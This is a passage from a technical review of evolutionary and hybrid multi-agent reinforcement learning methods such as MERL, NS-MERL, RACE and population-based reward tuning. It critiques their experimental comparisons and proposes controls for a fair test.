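In the three games, all the gradient learners used a discount factor of 0.95. Most of the settings came from earlier work on MADDPG, so if anything they should have favoured MADDPG.

On the rover task, MERL's learner used a discount factor of 0.5 and the baselines used 0.97. The high value makes sense for the baselines because a reward 50 steps away keeps about 22% of its value at 0.97 and practically nothing at 0.5, so a learner with the lower value could hardly learn from a reward at the end of an episode. MERL avoids this problem because its learner never uses the team reward and evolution doesn't discount it.

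But the lower discount factor also makes the critic's predictions easier to learn. At 0.5, the critic has to predict rewards over roughly the next two steps, compared with about 33 at 0.97. A distance reward gives useful feedback on every step, so the short horizon does little harm. Khadka and colleagues don't report how MERL does at 0.97 or whether they tried other values for the baselines, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from this setting. It can't explain the whole gap, since MADDPG's rovers had learned to drive despite the harder prediction problem.

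A setting that all the learners share may suit some better than others. On the rover task, a reward at the end of an episode reaches each earlier step through slow copies of the networks, which move only 0.00001 of the way towards the current networks at each update, so every step adds a lag of about 100,000 updates. A reward 20 steps away would take roughly two million updates to have its full effect on the critic, although networks can shorten this by generalising between similar states.

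This delay matters much less for MERL, whose learner gets a reward at every step and looks only about two steps ahead. The delay may have held back the baselines when one rover was enough to observe a point, because they would then have had some team rewards to learn from, whereas they probably had hardly any when seven rovers were needed.

The critics also differed in size, with two hidden layers of 100 units in MERL and two of 300 in the baselines. A larger network seems reasonable for the baselines because their critics process the whole team's observations and actions. But a larger critic isn't necessarily better, and without runs at both sizes we can't tell which methods the difference helped.

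### Missing competitors

The gradient baselines predate MAPPO, the standard method in many later team benchmarks. QMIX existed but wasn't included. It normally chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it would have needed some adaptation for these tasks, where agents move with continuous controls. MAPPO with the team reward alone might also have failed, as it did on most of the win-or-lose StarCraft maps that Nimonkar and colleagues tested. MAPPO with a mixed reward would be a stronger baseline.

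D++ is an even more relevant omission because Rahmattalabi and colleagues designed it for tightly coupled rover teams, and Khadka and colleagues adapted their rover task from the same paper. Khadka's group notes that methods without reward shaping had failed when a point needed more than six rovers, but they don't compare MERL with D++. A comparison would help a designer who can calculate $G$ for imaginary situations. MERL needs a hand-written reward for each agent, and D++ needs extra evaluations of $G$, so the better choice may depend on which is easier to provide.

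### Later comparisons with MERL

Researchers still use the rover task. Aydeniz and colleagues refer readers to the MERL paper for details of their test environments, but their 2026 version of the task gives the points different values and changes the agents' rewards. MERL scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Other researchers have partly checked MERL by using it as a baseline. The survey by Li and colleagues mentions one comparison, on the simulated particle tasks that MADDPG made popular, in which CEMARL, a 2023 method that uses a different evolutionary algorithm, did better than MERL. This suggests that MERL's evolutionary algorithm isn't the best one to combine with a gradient learner, but it doesn't test whether splitting the rewards helps, since CEMARL splits them too.

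The survey also reports that the hybrid in *RACE* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2023) beat MERL on StarCraft maps and simulated robot bodies, but those tasks provide only team rewards, so MERL presumably had no individual rewards to optimise separately. Everyone who wrote *RACE* also worked on the survey, so the survey is a less independent source on this comparison.

Li and colleagues describe the tasks in the original MERL experiments as simple. Peng, Li and Hao object in *Enhancing Graph-based Coordination with Evolutionary Algorithms for Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that hybrids of this kind explore widely but don't model how the agents depend on one another. That fits MERL, which leaves coordination to random variation and selection. The rover results show that this can be enough on a flat map with a few points, but they provide little evidence about tasks with longer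 sequences of joint actions.

The survey's table lists MATD3 as MERL's gradient method, but the original paper uses TD3 with a critic that evaluates one agent at a time. Replacing it with a critic for the whole team would change how much computation the method needs and what it can learn, so anyone who repeats the experiments should also check which learner they are using.

### Controls for a fair test

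A new test of MERL on the rover task should include the following controls:

1. **Equal tuning effort.** Every method gets the same number of trial runs to choose its own discount factor, learning rates and reward weights. *ERL-Re$^2$* does this for one setting, running each baseline with populations of 5 and 10 and reporting the better result.
2. **Equal total steps.** The count includes all teams, all learners and any training before evolution starts. Computing time belongs next to it, since gradient updates and extra evaluations of $G$ don't appear in a step count.
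3. **Evolution alone.** It uses the same fitness, selection and mutation as MERL, plus a separate search for the best population size.
4. **The gradient learner alone.** It runs with the team reward, the agent-specific reward and a mixed reward. It should be the same learner that the hybrid contains. In the *RACE* experiments, Li and colleagues ran all the methods on MATD3 for the robot tasks and on another common learner, FACMAC, for StarCraft.
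5. **A hybrid without the split.** The population and migration stay the same, but the learner trains on the mixed reward.
6. **Training first and evolving later.** The learner teaches the rovers to drive, and evolution then continues without it.
7. **A shaped team reward.** Evolution runs with D++ as each rover's fitness, as in the experiments by Rahmattalabi and colleagues.
8. **The raw team reward as the score.** Each finished team plays new episodes, and the designer compares the average $G$ without any shaping terms or discounting. In games with an adversary, all the teams face the same opponents.

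Including MERL, this makes eight set-ups on the rover task: three for the gradient learner (one for each reward) and five for MERL and the other methods. At 2 million steps per run, testing all eight with ten seeds and three coupling requirements would take 480 million steps, not counting tuning. That is fewer steps than five of the 100-million-step evolution runs in Khadka and colleagues' appendix.

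## Later hybrids: other agent-specific rewards and other kinds of transfer

MERL still needs a hand-written reward for each agent, and its gradient learner transfers skills by copying a whole team into the population. Later methods change the rewards, the form of transfer, or both. Several come from Kagan Tumer's group at Oregon State University, which also worked on MERL, so they are often tested on the same rover task.

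### Rewarding new observations

With the distance reward, every migrant team drives to the nearest points. In *Learning Diverse Multiagent Behaviors*, Aydeniz (2025) considers task-specific rewards like this a weakness of MERL. Such rewards are hard to align with the team's goal, and when the team reward is sparse, MERL tends to search only a narrow range of policies. The alternative is to reward agents for exploring.

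Aydeniz, Nickelson and Tumer (2022), in *Entropy-Based Local Fitnesses for Evolutionary Multiagent Systems*, tried this inside MERL. Evolution still selects on the team reward, but the gradient learner now maximises a reward for variety:

1. Convert each of the rover's sensor readings to 1 if the sensor detects something and to 0 if it doesn't.
2. Count how often the rover has seen the resulting pattern in this episode, including now. Call this number $n$.
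3. Give the rover a reward of $1/n$.
4. If the rover is at a point of interest, multiply the reward by the point's value.

For example, a rover that sees patterns x, y and z and then y again gets 1/2 for the last step. The method takes its name from Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s$$

where $p_s$ is the share of steps on which the rover saw pattern $s$. Entropy is highest when the rover sees all patterns equally often. The reward isn't the entropy itself, but it pushes in the same direction. Away from the points, a rover that sees one pattern for 50 steps earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, while one that sees 50 different patterns earns 50.

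The coarse conversion to on/off readings in the first step matters because almost every observation would be new if the sensor values were left raw, and the rover would earn 1 at nearly every step whatever it did. After the conversion, a rover on empty ground keeps getting the same row of zeros, so its reward falls until it finds something.

Aydeniz and colleagues compared this novelty reward with a distance reward on two maps with six rovers, where each point needed four of them. The novelty reward did better on both maps. The two rewards did about equally well on simpler tasks.

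The distance reward in this comparison was the observation radius divided by the distance to the closest point, whereas Khadka and colleagues described theirs as the negative distance. With a radius of 1, a rover that moves from 5 units away to 4 gains 0.05 under the newer formula, while one that moves from 2 units to 1 gains 0.5. The signal is therefore weakest far from a point, where an untrained rover needs it most. The comparison may therefore understate how well the original reward works.

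### Novelty-seeking MERL

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2023), in *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea into NS-MERL and tested it much more widely. The agent-specific reward has nearly the same form:

$$r_i^t = \frac{V_i^t}{n_i^t}$$

Here $n_i^t$ is the pattern count, and $V_i^t$ is the value of the point whose observation radius the rover has entered, or 1 if the rover is not within any point's radius. A variant, NS-D, also multiplies the reward by ten times the rover's difference reward when the difference reward is positive.

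This formula encourages a rover to wait at a point, but only for a while. Suppose the rover arrives at a point worth 5 and its sensors show a new pattern that doesn't change. It earns 5, 2.5, 1.67, 1.25, 1 and then 0.83 on successive steps. A new pattern away from any point earns 1, so the rover does at least as well by staying for five steps, and after that it should leave if it can find a new pattern elsewhere. If a teammate drives into an empty sensor quadrant, the pattern changes and the reward may rise again. A distance reward would keep the rover at its nearest point for as long as that point remained.

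The table summarises the four sets of experiments, each averaged over five runs.

| Points on the map | Rovers | Rovers needed per point | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of equal value | 6 | 1, 2 or 4 | NS-D strong throughout |
| 3 inner worth 2, 3 outer worth 5 | 3 to 18 | 1 to 6 | Distance reward better at 1 and 2, but fails from 4 |
| 1 to 4 pairs, one inner and one outer | 4 to 16 | 4 | NS-MERL scales better |
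| 9 in three layers worth 2, 5 and 10 | 8 | High | NS-MERL well ahead |

On the second map, there were always three times as many rovers as each point needed. The points are worth 21 in total, and the team score is the share of that value observed. With 15 rovers and five needed per point, the average score was 0.40 for NS-MERL and 0.05 for the distance reward. Observing all three inner points would score 6/21, or 0.29, so the NS-MERL teams must have reached outer points at least some of the time. A single inner point scores about 0.10, so the distance-reward teams usually observed nothing. Heat maps show the distance-reward rovers mostly stuck around the centre, while the NS-MERL rovers spread out over both rings.

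The distance reward probably does better at low coupling because, when one or two rovers are enough, driving straight to the nearest point wastes less time than looking for new patterns. Designers should therefore estimate how tightly coupled the task is before replacing a distance reward.

On the first map, Aydeniz and colleagues also compared NS-MERL with Never Give Up, a novelty reward for single agents that uses a trained neural network to judge whether observations are similar. Never Give Up failed at higher coupling but did better than plain NS-MERL when one rover was enough, although according to the chart's caption, NS-MERL did better everywhere.

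Removing parts of the reward on the map with nine points (an ablation) showed how much each contributed. Teams whose reward used only the value of the points learned slowly and ended up performing about as well as those with the distance reward. Teams with only the count did better, and those with the product of the two did much better still. The most successful version therefore relies on task knowledge, because it uses the points' locations and values during training. The designer also has to choose how coarsely to convert the sensor readings and may have to rescale the values, because a multiplier below 1 would discourage visits.

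There are other reasons for caution. The paper lists a critic learning rate of 0.1, although its settings are supposed to match MERL's, and MERL used 0.00001 on the rover task. This may be a misprint. Aydeniz also warns that NS-MERL doesn't scale to observations with many dimensions, and that coverage-seeking agents may ignore the risk of hitting a teammate unless the objective includes that risk.

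### Taking teammates into account

Two rovers can both earn a full novelty reward for exploring the same area. In their 2026 paper, Aydeniz and colleagues try to avoid this duplication with counterfactual conditional likelihood rewards. The raw reward compares an agent's new observation with its previous one, given what its teammates observe now:

$$\hat r_i^t = \log p(o_i^t \mid o_{-i}^t) - \log p(o_i^{t-1} \mid o_{-i}^t)$$

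This reward resembles a difference reward, but it measures the agent's contribution to exploration rather than to the team score. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had stayed where it was.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method estimates them by counting:

1. A random network that never trains turns each agent's observation into four numbers. Together, the agents' numbers describe the team's situation.
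2. The method repeats this with agent $i$'s previous observation in place of its new one.
3. For both versions, it finds the distance to the $k$-th most similar team situation in its memory, and takes the larger distance as a radius.
4. It counts how many of agent $i$'s own stored observations lie within that radius of the new observation ($n_{\text{new}}$) and of the previous one ($n_{\text{old}}$).
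5. It computes $\hat r_i = \psi(n_{\text{new}}+1) - \psi(n_{\text{old}}+1)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

The teammates affect the result only through the radius, since the counts use agent $i$'s observations alone.

One more step makes the reward positive and limits it to 5:

$$r_i = \min\!\big(5,\; \ln(1 + e^{-\hat r_i})\big)$$

Anyone who implements this should look closely at the minus sign. The table shows its effect for three made-up pairs of counts.

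| Similar to new observation | Similar to previous one | Raw reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −1.59 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.19 |

The final reward is highest when the agent moves to an observation that is rarer than its last one. Aydeniz and colleagues say they intended the opposite, with more reward for observations that fit the team's joint behaviour. But both their text and their pseudocode include the negation, so the experiments presumably used the version that rewards rarer observations.

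Unlike MERL, this method has no population and doesn't split the rewards. A single MAPPO learner maximises

$$m_i^t = G^t + V(s_t)\big(r_i^t + \alpha\, u_i^t\big)$$

where $u_i^t$ is a reward for the novelty of the agent's own observations, $\alpha$ is its weight, and $V$ is again the value of a point that the rover has entered. The basic version leaves out $u_i^t$.

In the rover experiments, the likelihood reward did better than local novelty alone with both one and two points on the map. The hardest tests had a single point that required every rover on the team, with teams of three to six. Local novelty failed in these tests, but teams with the likelihood reward learned to meet at the point. The likelihood reward also did better in predator-prey, keep-away and Physical Deception, with three agents against a learning adversary and no multiplier for valuable locations. All results are averages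 over ten runs. The experiments don't include MERL or NS-MERL.

The best weight $\alpha$ still depends on the task. Aydeniz and colleagues tried five values from 0.1 to 1. A weight of 0.5 worked best on tasks where local novelty did moderately well on its own, and 0.1 on tasks where it failed. The designer also sets the cap, the multiplier and the relative size of the team reward. In the table, moving to the rarer observation earns 1.09 more than a step with no change. On a map with only one point, observing it earns a team reward of 1, so as the formula stands, a few steps of exploration can earn more than success. Aydeniz and colleagues also expect the density estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

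### Several skills and different kinds of agent

A single local reward may not suit a whole episode. MAEDyS, another extension of MERL, gives agents several local rewards and chooses among them during evolution. For example, one reward could teach rovers to approach points and another could teach them to approach teammates. A rover would use the first skill at the start and the second when a nearby group needs another member. The designer wouldn't need to combine the two rewards into one formula, but would still have to write both and think of every skill the team needs.

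Some teams also need members that behave differently from one another. Dixit and Tumer (2022), in *Balancing Teams with Quality-Diversity for Heterogeneous Multiagent Coordination*, argue that MERL leaves no room for an explicit search for diverse behaviour. Their method, BEHT, keeps the two rewards apart but evolves teams from a common pool of individual policies:

1. Train a pool of policies on an agent-specific reward with PPO, the single-agent method behind MAPPO.
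2. Record how each policy behaves, and use an algorithm that compresses these records to place similar policies close together on a map of behaviours.
3. Copy a random policy, mutate it, train it on the agent-specific reward and place it on the map. If no other policy is close, it joins the pool. Otherwise it competes with the closest one, and the policy with the higher agent-specific reward stays.
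4. After many such additions, form teams from random members of the pool, evolve them on the team reward, and keep the policies whose teams scored most in total.
5. Draw a new map from the behaviour of the policies that remain, and return to step 3.

The last step uses the team reward to guide later exploration without adding it to any agent's reward. The new map spreads out the differences among policies from successful teams, so the search looks for more variety of that kind.

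The test was a rover task with limited energy. A rover with observation radius $o$ and speed $v$ uses $0.5o + 0.3v$ units of energy per step, so a rover with radius 2 and speed 6 uses the same 2.8 units as one with radius 5 and speed 1. Some points lose value at every step, which favours fast rovers, and others are hard to detect without a wide observation radius. A good team needs both kinds of rover in the right numbers. Dixit and Tumer report a significant improvement over two methods that encourage diverse behaviour, Malthusian reinforcement learning and the intrinsic curiosity module.

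Two of BEHT's selection rules could lead to poor choices of policy. Similar policies compete on the agent-specific reward, so if the map puts a rover that waits for teammates next to one that drives on, the wrong one may survive. Adding up team scores also favours policies that happen to be in many teams, which averaging would avoid. For example, a policy in four teams that score 0.2 each has a total of 0.8, more than a policy whose only team scores 0.6.

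### Sharing encoders instead of copying whole networks

In RACE, the 2023 hybrid that beat MERL in its developers' tests, crossover and mutation can't damage the part of the network that reads the sensors. The policy of agent $i$ in team $j$ is

$$\pi_j^i(o_i) = \text{act}\big(Z_i(o_i)^\top W_j^i + b_j^i\big)$$

The encoder $Z_i$ is a nonlinear network that turns the observation into a list of features. All teams share the same encoder for agent $i$, but each team has its own linear layer, $W_j^i$ and $b_j^i$, which turns the features into an action. The output function "act" is fixed. Evolution changes only the linear layers. With 100 features and two outputs, that is 202 numbers per agent, or about 1,200 for a team of six, compared with roughly 17,000 weights in MERL's rover network. *ERL-Re²* (2022) uses the same division for single agents.

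Because the encoder has to be useful to all the teams, Li and colleagues train it with two critics. One critic evaluates the gradient-trained team. The other takes a team's linear weights as an extra input, so a single network can estimate the return of every team in the population. The encoder learns features that raise both estimates.

Another training term makes each agent's features more informative about the full state, which helps agents that see only part of it. This term gives more weight to states with a high estimated value, because Li and colleagues worry that detailed information about failed collaboration could otherwise lead the team to settle for a poor strategy.

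RACE also evolves teams agent by agent. Crossover swaps the linear layers of chosen agents between two teams, and mutation changes the linear layers of chosen agents within one team. Suppose rover 1 drives to P1 in team A and rover 2 drives to P2 in team B, while their teammates wander. Swapping rover 2's layers between the teams produces one team that covers both points. MERL's crossover is less likely to exchange exactly one agent's behaviour.

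RACE keeps MERL's exchange of data and policies, and its shared encoder adds a faster form of transfer because any improvement to the encoder reaches every team immediately. However, sharing the encoder also weakens the protection that elites have in MERL. RACE can leave an elite's linear layers unchanged, but each encoder update may still change how that team behaves.

Li and colleagues report that RACE consistently outperformed other algorithms on StarCraft battles and on multiagent MuJoCo, in which several agents each control part of a simulated body. The later survey by Li and colleagues lists only team rewards for these tasks, so the result supports RACE's way of sharing knowledge but isn't evidence against splitting the rewards.

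### Copying the best evolved policy back to the learner

Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, reverse MERL's direction of transfer in ACE-MAPPO. It trains pairs of simulated aircraft that fight another pair at long range. Both aircraft use one shared policy, and every 20 training episodes the method does the following:

1. It creates five variants of the learner's network by adding random noise and a push towards less predictable actions.
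2. The variants and the current learner each play ten rounds against opponents from a pool.
3. If the best variant's fitness is more than 5 above the learner's, the learner's weights move part of the way towards it: $\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\theta + \tau\theta_{\text{best}}$. The step size $\tau$ shrinks during training.
4. The best variant's episodes go into the replay buffer with extra priority, whether or not it passed the margin.

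The margin of 5 is meant to keep a slightly lucky variant from changing the learner, but it may be too small. A win adds 1,000 to the result term and a loss subtracts 1,000, and the term has a weight of 0.3. For two aircraft, turning one loss into a win therefore raises the total by 1,200 without discounting, or by 120 when averaged over ten rounds. A single lucky round could easily exceed the margin unless discounting greatly reduces the result term.

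ACE-MAPPO doesn't split the rewards either. Both halves use the same sum, which weights the result at 0.3, a good position relative to the enemy at 0.4 and avoiding missiles at 0.3. Li and colleagues chose these weights empirically. Splitting the rewards would make this direction of transfer harder to use. If MERL copied its best team into a learner with a distance reward, gradient updates would pull the rovers back towards their nearest points.

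The trained team won about 90% of its recent training fights after roughly 1,000 episodes. It learned faster than MAPPO and reached a higher average reward. Li and colleagues found that removing the transfer from the best variant slowed the start of learning, and that removing the prioritised replay slowed the rise in win rate.

The comparison may favour the hybrid, though. Its charts cover 2,500 training episodes, but the evaluations add 60 episodes for every 20 of training. If the charts exclude these extra episodes, ACE-MAPPO used about four times as much simulation as MAPPO for the same number of training episodes.

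### How much the split contributes

The methods differ in whether the gradient learner and evolution pursue the same reward:

| Method | The learner maximises | Evolution selects on |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | Distance reward on the rover task | Team reward |
| NS-MERL and its 2022 predecessor | Novelty reward | Team reward |
| BEHT | Agent-specific reward | Team reward |
| RACE | Team reward | Team reward |
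| ACE-MAPPO | Weighted sum | The same weighted sum |
| Likelihood reward with MAPPO | Sum of team and exploration rewards | No evolution |

RACE and ACE-MAPPO both improved on their gradient learners without separating any rewards, so some of MERL's advantage over MATD3 may also have come from having a population and sharing its data. RACE's improvement isn't purely due to its population, because the method also adds a new encoder and new training terms. ACE-MAPPO's ablation of the transfer is more specific and suggests that evolved policies can help a learner even when both have the same reward.

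However, the learners in these studies got useful feedback from their rewards. The usual StarCraft reward includes points for damage, and ACE-MAPPO has dense terms for position and survival. If a rover team never scores, RACE's critics can't train the encoder to pick out the features that matter. RACE therefore doesn't show that a tightly coupled team can learn without an agent-specific reward.

The NS-MERL experiments are closer to the rover problem. They keep the population, selection and migration the same and change only the learner's reward. In the test with 15 rovers, this change raised the score from 0.05 to 0.40, a difference that a population alone can't explain. The experiments show that the choice of agent-specific reward matters, but they don't test whether that reward has to stay separate from the team reward.

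NS-D's learner does receive information about the team score, through the difference reward. This helped when one rover per point was enough and made little difference in more tightly coupled tasks, which hints that letting team information into the learner may not do much harm. However, NS-D multiplies the rewards instead of adding them, and the extra factor applies only once the team has scored.

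Results with the likelihood reward cast more direct doubt on whether a split is needed. A single MAPPO learner trained on a sum of rewards succeeded even when six rovers had to meet at the map's only point. In the original MERL experiments, gradient learners trained on a sum failed when a point needed three rovers. The two studies used different learners, maps and dense rewards, so the earlier failures may have been due as much to the distance reward as to adding it to $G$.

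The original MERL experiments lacked a control that used a hybrid without the split, and that control would be useful here too. If NS-MERL's learner also received the team reward and the team still scored near 0.40 in the 15-rover test, the novelty reward and the population would be enough to explain that score.

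## Letting an outer search choose the rewards

MERL uses the team reward to search for policies and leaves the agent-specific reward as the designer wrote it. A designer can also divide the work the other way. An inner learner trains the agents on dense rewards, and an outer process changes those rewards according to how well the trained team scores on $G$. If $w$ stands for the adjustable part of the rewards, the problem is

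$$\max_w\; J_G(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \text{Train}(w)$$

where $\text{Train}(w)$ is the joint policy that the inner learner ends up with. A designer who trains a team with each of several weights and keeps the best one is already doing this by hand. The automatic methods differ in what they adjust, which can be a few weights, a neural network or a short program, and in how much training they do before each adjustment.

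### Evolving reward weights against match results

The first large demonstrations came from DeepMind and used population-based training, in which many agents learn at once and the weaker ones copy the stronger. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player makes 4,500 decisions per game, so the result alone is a very sparse reward. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag. Each agent turned these events into dense rewards using 13 adjustable weights, which the outer process changed to raise the agent's chance of winning.

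Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied the idea to simulated football with two players a side. A match lasts up to 45 seconds and ends with the first goal. Every player learns from a weighted sum of four rewards: one for scoring, a penalty for conceding, and two dense rewards for the player's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. None of them mentions passing. The loop runs as follows, with 32 players in the population:

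1. Draw four players at random and let them play a match, so that everyone meets many different teammates and opponents.
2. Update each player's policy by gradient, using its own weighted rewards.
3. Update the players' Elo ratings, a measure of strength borrowed from chess, using only the match result.
4. Compare a player with a randomly chosen other. If the ratings give it less than a 47% chance of winning, it copies the other's network, and it takes over each of the other's settings with a probability of one half. The settings include the reward weights.
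5. Change each setting by about 20% with a probability of 10%, then let the player learn for a while before comparing it again.

Suppose a player rated 1,000 meets one rated 1,030 in step 4. The weaker player's expected win rate is about 46%, so it copies the stronger one. If the stronger player gives ball-chasing a weight of 0.05, the copy may inherit that weight and may then change it to 0.04 or 0.06. When the new weight helps the copy win, its rating goes up and others start copying it, so the weight can spread without anyone understanding why it was better.

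A player has to process 2 billion frames before its first comparison and another 400 million before each later one. After copying, it stops learning until its replay buffer has filled with fresh data, so it doesn't train on experience from its old policy.

The Capture the Flag loop was similar, with 30 agents, but anyone reimplementing it should check the threshold for copying. According to the text, an agent copies a rival if its own chance of winning is below 70%. Read literally, this rule would make an agent that beats a weaker rival in 60% of games copy that rival. Jaderberg and colleagues presumably meant that the better agent has to win at least 70% of games before the other copies it.

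### How the weights changed

In both games, the best weights changed during training. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agents first put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. In football, the weight on running towards the ball dropped quickly. The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero and recovered towards the end, so the players learned to attack before learning to defend.

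One version of the football system also gave each reward its own discount factor. The players came to value goals over longer and longer periods but looked only a short way ahead when chasing the ball, which a single discount factor wouldn't allow. The search also changed the reward weights much as a hand-written schedule for fading out a dense reward would.

At first the players all ran straight at the ball, but later they spread out and passed over longer distances. Liu and colleagues tested their passing by giving one player the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate to the left or right. After 5 billion training steps, the players completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 on the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56. This is good evidence that simple individual rewards can lead to teamwork when match results control their weights.

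### What the ablations isolate

In Capture the Flag, agents trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing. Agents with fixed rewards improved but stayed below the level of strong human players, which the full system exceeded. But the fixed rewards were the game's default points, which nobody had designed for training agents. The full system also differed from these two baselines in training a population of agents and giving them a more elaborate memory. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested intermediate versions and report that combining all the parts worked best.

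The football experiments added one component at a time. Results improved quickly once copying and mutation began, at 2 billion steps. Adding dense rewards let the players beat a random opponent much sooner. With separate discount factors, the team reached an average lead of 0.2 goals over the test teams after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, although it ended up slightly weaker against them. The experiments did not include a population with dense rewards at fixed weights and everything else still evolving, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the rewards and how much from copying good networks and tuning the learning rates.

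Match results are also hard to use as the outer score, because no single number captures a football team's strength. Three of the test teams formed a cycle, in which A avoided defeat against B in 60% of matches, B against C in 71%, and C against A in 65%. With cycles like this, a team's Elo rating depends on which other teams are in the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, adding more players who choose scissors raises the rating of those who choose rock. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted their test opponents by Nash averaging, which finds a mixture of teams that no opponent can exploit and isn't affected by duplicate teams. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) also used Nash averaging during training, to compute the fitness scores that drive selection in the population.

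*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes tuning shaped rewards for sophisticated football as "extremely hard and computationally expensive". The researchers gave up on finding one best reward and instead wrote several, trained a separate population on each, and kept the best team from each population to build a varied pool. A distance reward produced a team that pressed high up the pitch, and a defensive reward produced a stronger defence. But when they put the game's built-in opponent into the population, the trained team always settled on the same strategy, whatever the reward.

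### Differentiating through a policy update

Evolution has to change a weight and then wait to see whether the agents win more often. A gradient method can estimate the effect of a change after a single policy update. LIIR, a 2019 method whose name stands for learning individual intrinsic reward, gives every agent its own learned reward and trains it this way. In simplified form, agent $i$ learns from $G^t + r_{\eta_i}(o_i^t, a_i^t)$, where $\eta_i$ are the adjustable weights of its learned reward. The two levels are

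$$\max_{\eta}\; J_G(\theta'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta, \eta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the policy's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $J_i$ is the agent's expected return from the sum of the two rewards. The chain rule then gives the direction in which to change the learned reward:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_G(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta_i'}{\partial \eta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta_i'} J_G(\theta')$$

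The first factor is how the policy would change if the agent's rewards changed slightly, and the second is how the team's return would change with the policy. Suppose a rover's policy has a single weight that sets its tendency to wait at a point, and $\eta$ is the reward for waiting. With a step size of 0.1, raising $\eta$ by 1 might raise the weight by 0.1. If each unit increase in the weight adds 0.4 to the team's expected return, raising $\eta$ by 1 adds about 0.04, so the outer search raises $\eta$. If waiting hurts the team, the search lowers $\eta$.

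This takes far less compute than training a new team for every candidate reward, but it measures the effect of only one update. A reward that teaches rovers to drive may raise $G$ only after thousands of updates, once they also meet, and until then the gradient doesn't reflect that benefit. If the team never scores, the estimate of the second factor is zero and $\eta$ doesn't change.

IRAT, from 2022, leaves the rewards unchanged and adjusts how much they influence the team. Each agent has two policies, one trained on its individual reward and one on the team reward, and each policy limits how far the other can move from it. The individual policy can therefore pull the team policy towards basic skills, much as migration does in MERL, but gradually instead of by copying. In the two-rover example, the individual policy drives rover 1 to the nearby point, so a limit that stays tight would keep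 the team policy there too.

### Reward programs written by a language model

A language model can change the form of the reward as well as its weights. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor have a model write short programs that compute a shaping reward for each agent. The setting is Overcooked, with soup deliveries as the team reward. During training, cook $i$ receives

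$$\tilde r_i^t = G^t + \lambda\, p_i(x_t)$$

where $p_i$ is the program's output for that cook, $x_t$ describes what just happened in the kitchen, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The search works like this:

1. Give the model a description of the task, a list of the available measurements and a summary of earlier attempts.
2. Ask it for four programs.
3. Reject any that are random, crash, or return the wrong type of output, after a limited number of attempts to repair them. Clip the rewards of the others to a fixed range.
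4. Train a team from scratch on each program with MAPPO, for 21 training iterations.
5. Rank the programs by the team's return from deliveries alone.
6. Report the results to the model, with some diagnostics, and ask for four new programs.

The experiments used two rounds, with eight candidates in total. The table shows the return from deliveries, plus or minus the standard deviation over test episodes.

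| Layout | Delivery reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 |

The biggest relative gains came in the two layouts where the cooks depend on each other most. In Coordination Ring, the cooks trained on deliveries alone made 11 invalid deliveries per episode, while the final team made fewer than one.

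Urgun and Gungor describe a nearly twelvefold rise in deliveries in that layout, but their table gives 0.15 before and 7.65 after, a factor of 51. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, which matches the reported return of 13 with a reward of 20 per soup and gives a ratio of 11.8.

The comparison is also less informative than it looks in the table, because the only baseline is the delivery reward. Wang and colleagues showed that hand-written dense rewards also help a great deal in Coordination Ring, so we can't tell from these results whether the model writes better rewards than a person would. Urgun and Gungor also don't report the number of training seeds, and the spread over test episodes doesn't include differences between training runs. Picking the best of several runs inflates the score somewhat through luck. If four programs are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average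 score about one standard deviation above a typical one. Retraining the winning program with new seeds would remove this bias.

The model receives diagnostics that measure how evenly the shaping rewards are divided between the cooks, how closely those rewards move together, and how strongly the cooks' actions depend on each other. The second, called "incentive alignment", compares the cooks' shaping rewards with each other, not with the team reward, so two cooks who both earn a bonus whenever they walk in circles would get a perfect score without delivering anything. This flaw does limited damage because the diagnostics don't determine which program is selected. The experiments don't include a search without the diagnostics, so it's unclear whether they help.

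The designer no longer writes the shaping terms, but still provides the measurements and sets $\lambda$.

### Rewards learned from rankings

ARMS (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a neural network to give dense rewards that rank behaviour in the same order as the original sparse ones. It alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn from the network's current rewards and store what happened. In the second, the method draws pairs of short segments from the store, checks which segment earned more of the original reward, and trains the network to give that segment the higher total. The learned reward replaces the original one, so there is no weight to balance the two.

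The justification is a theorem about order. Two rewards $R_i$ and $\hat R_i$ are equivalent in this sense if

$$R_i(\tau) \le R_i(\tau') \iff \hat R_i(\tau) \le \hat R_i(\tau')$$

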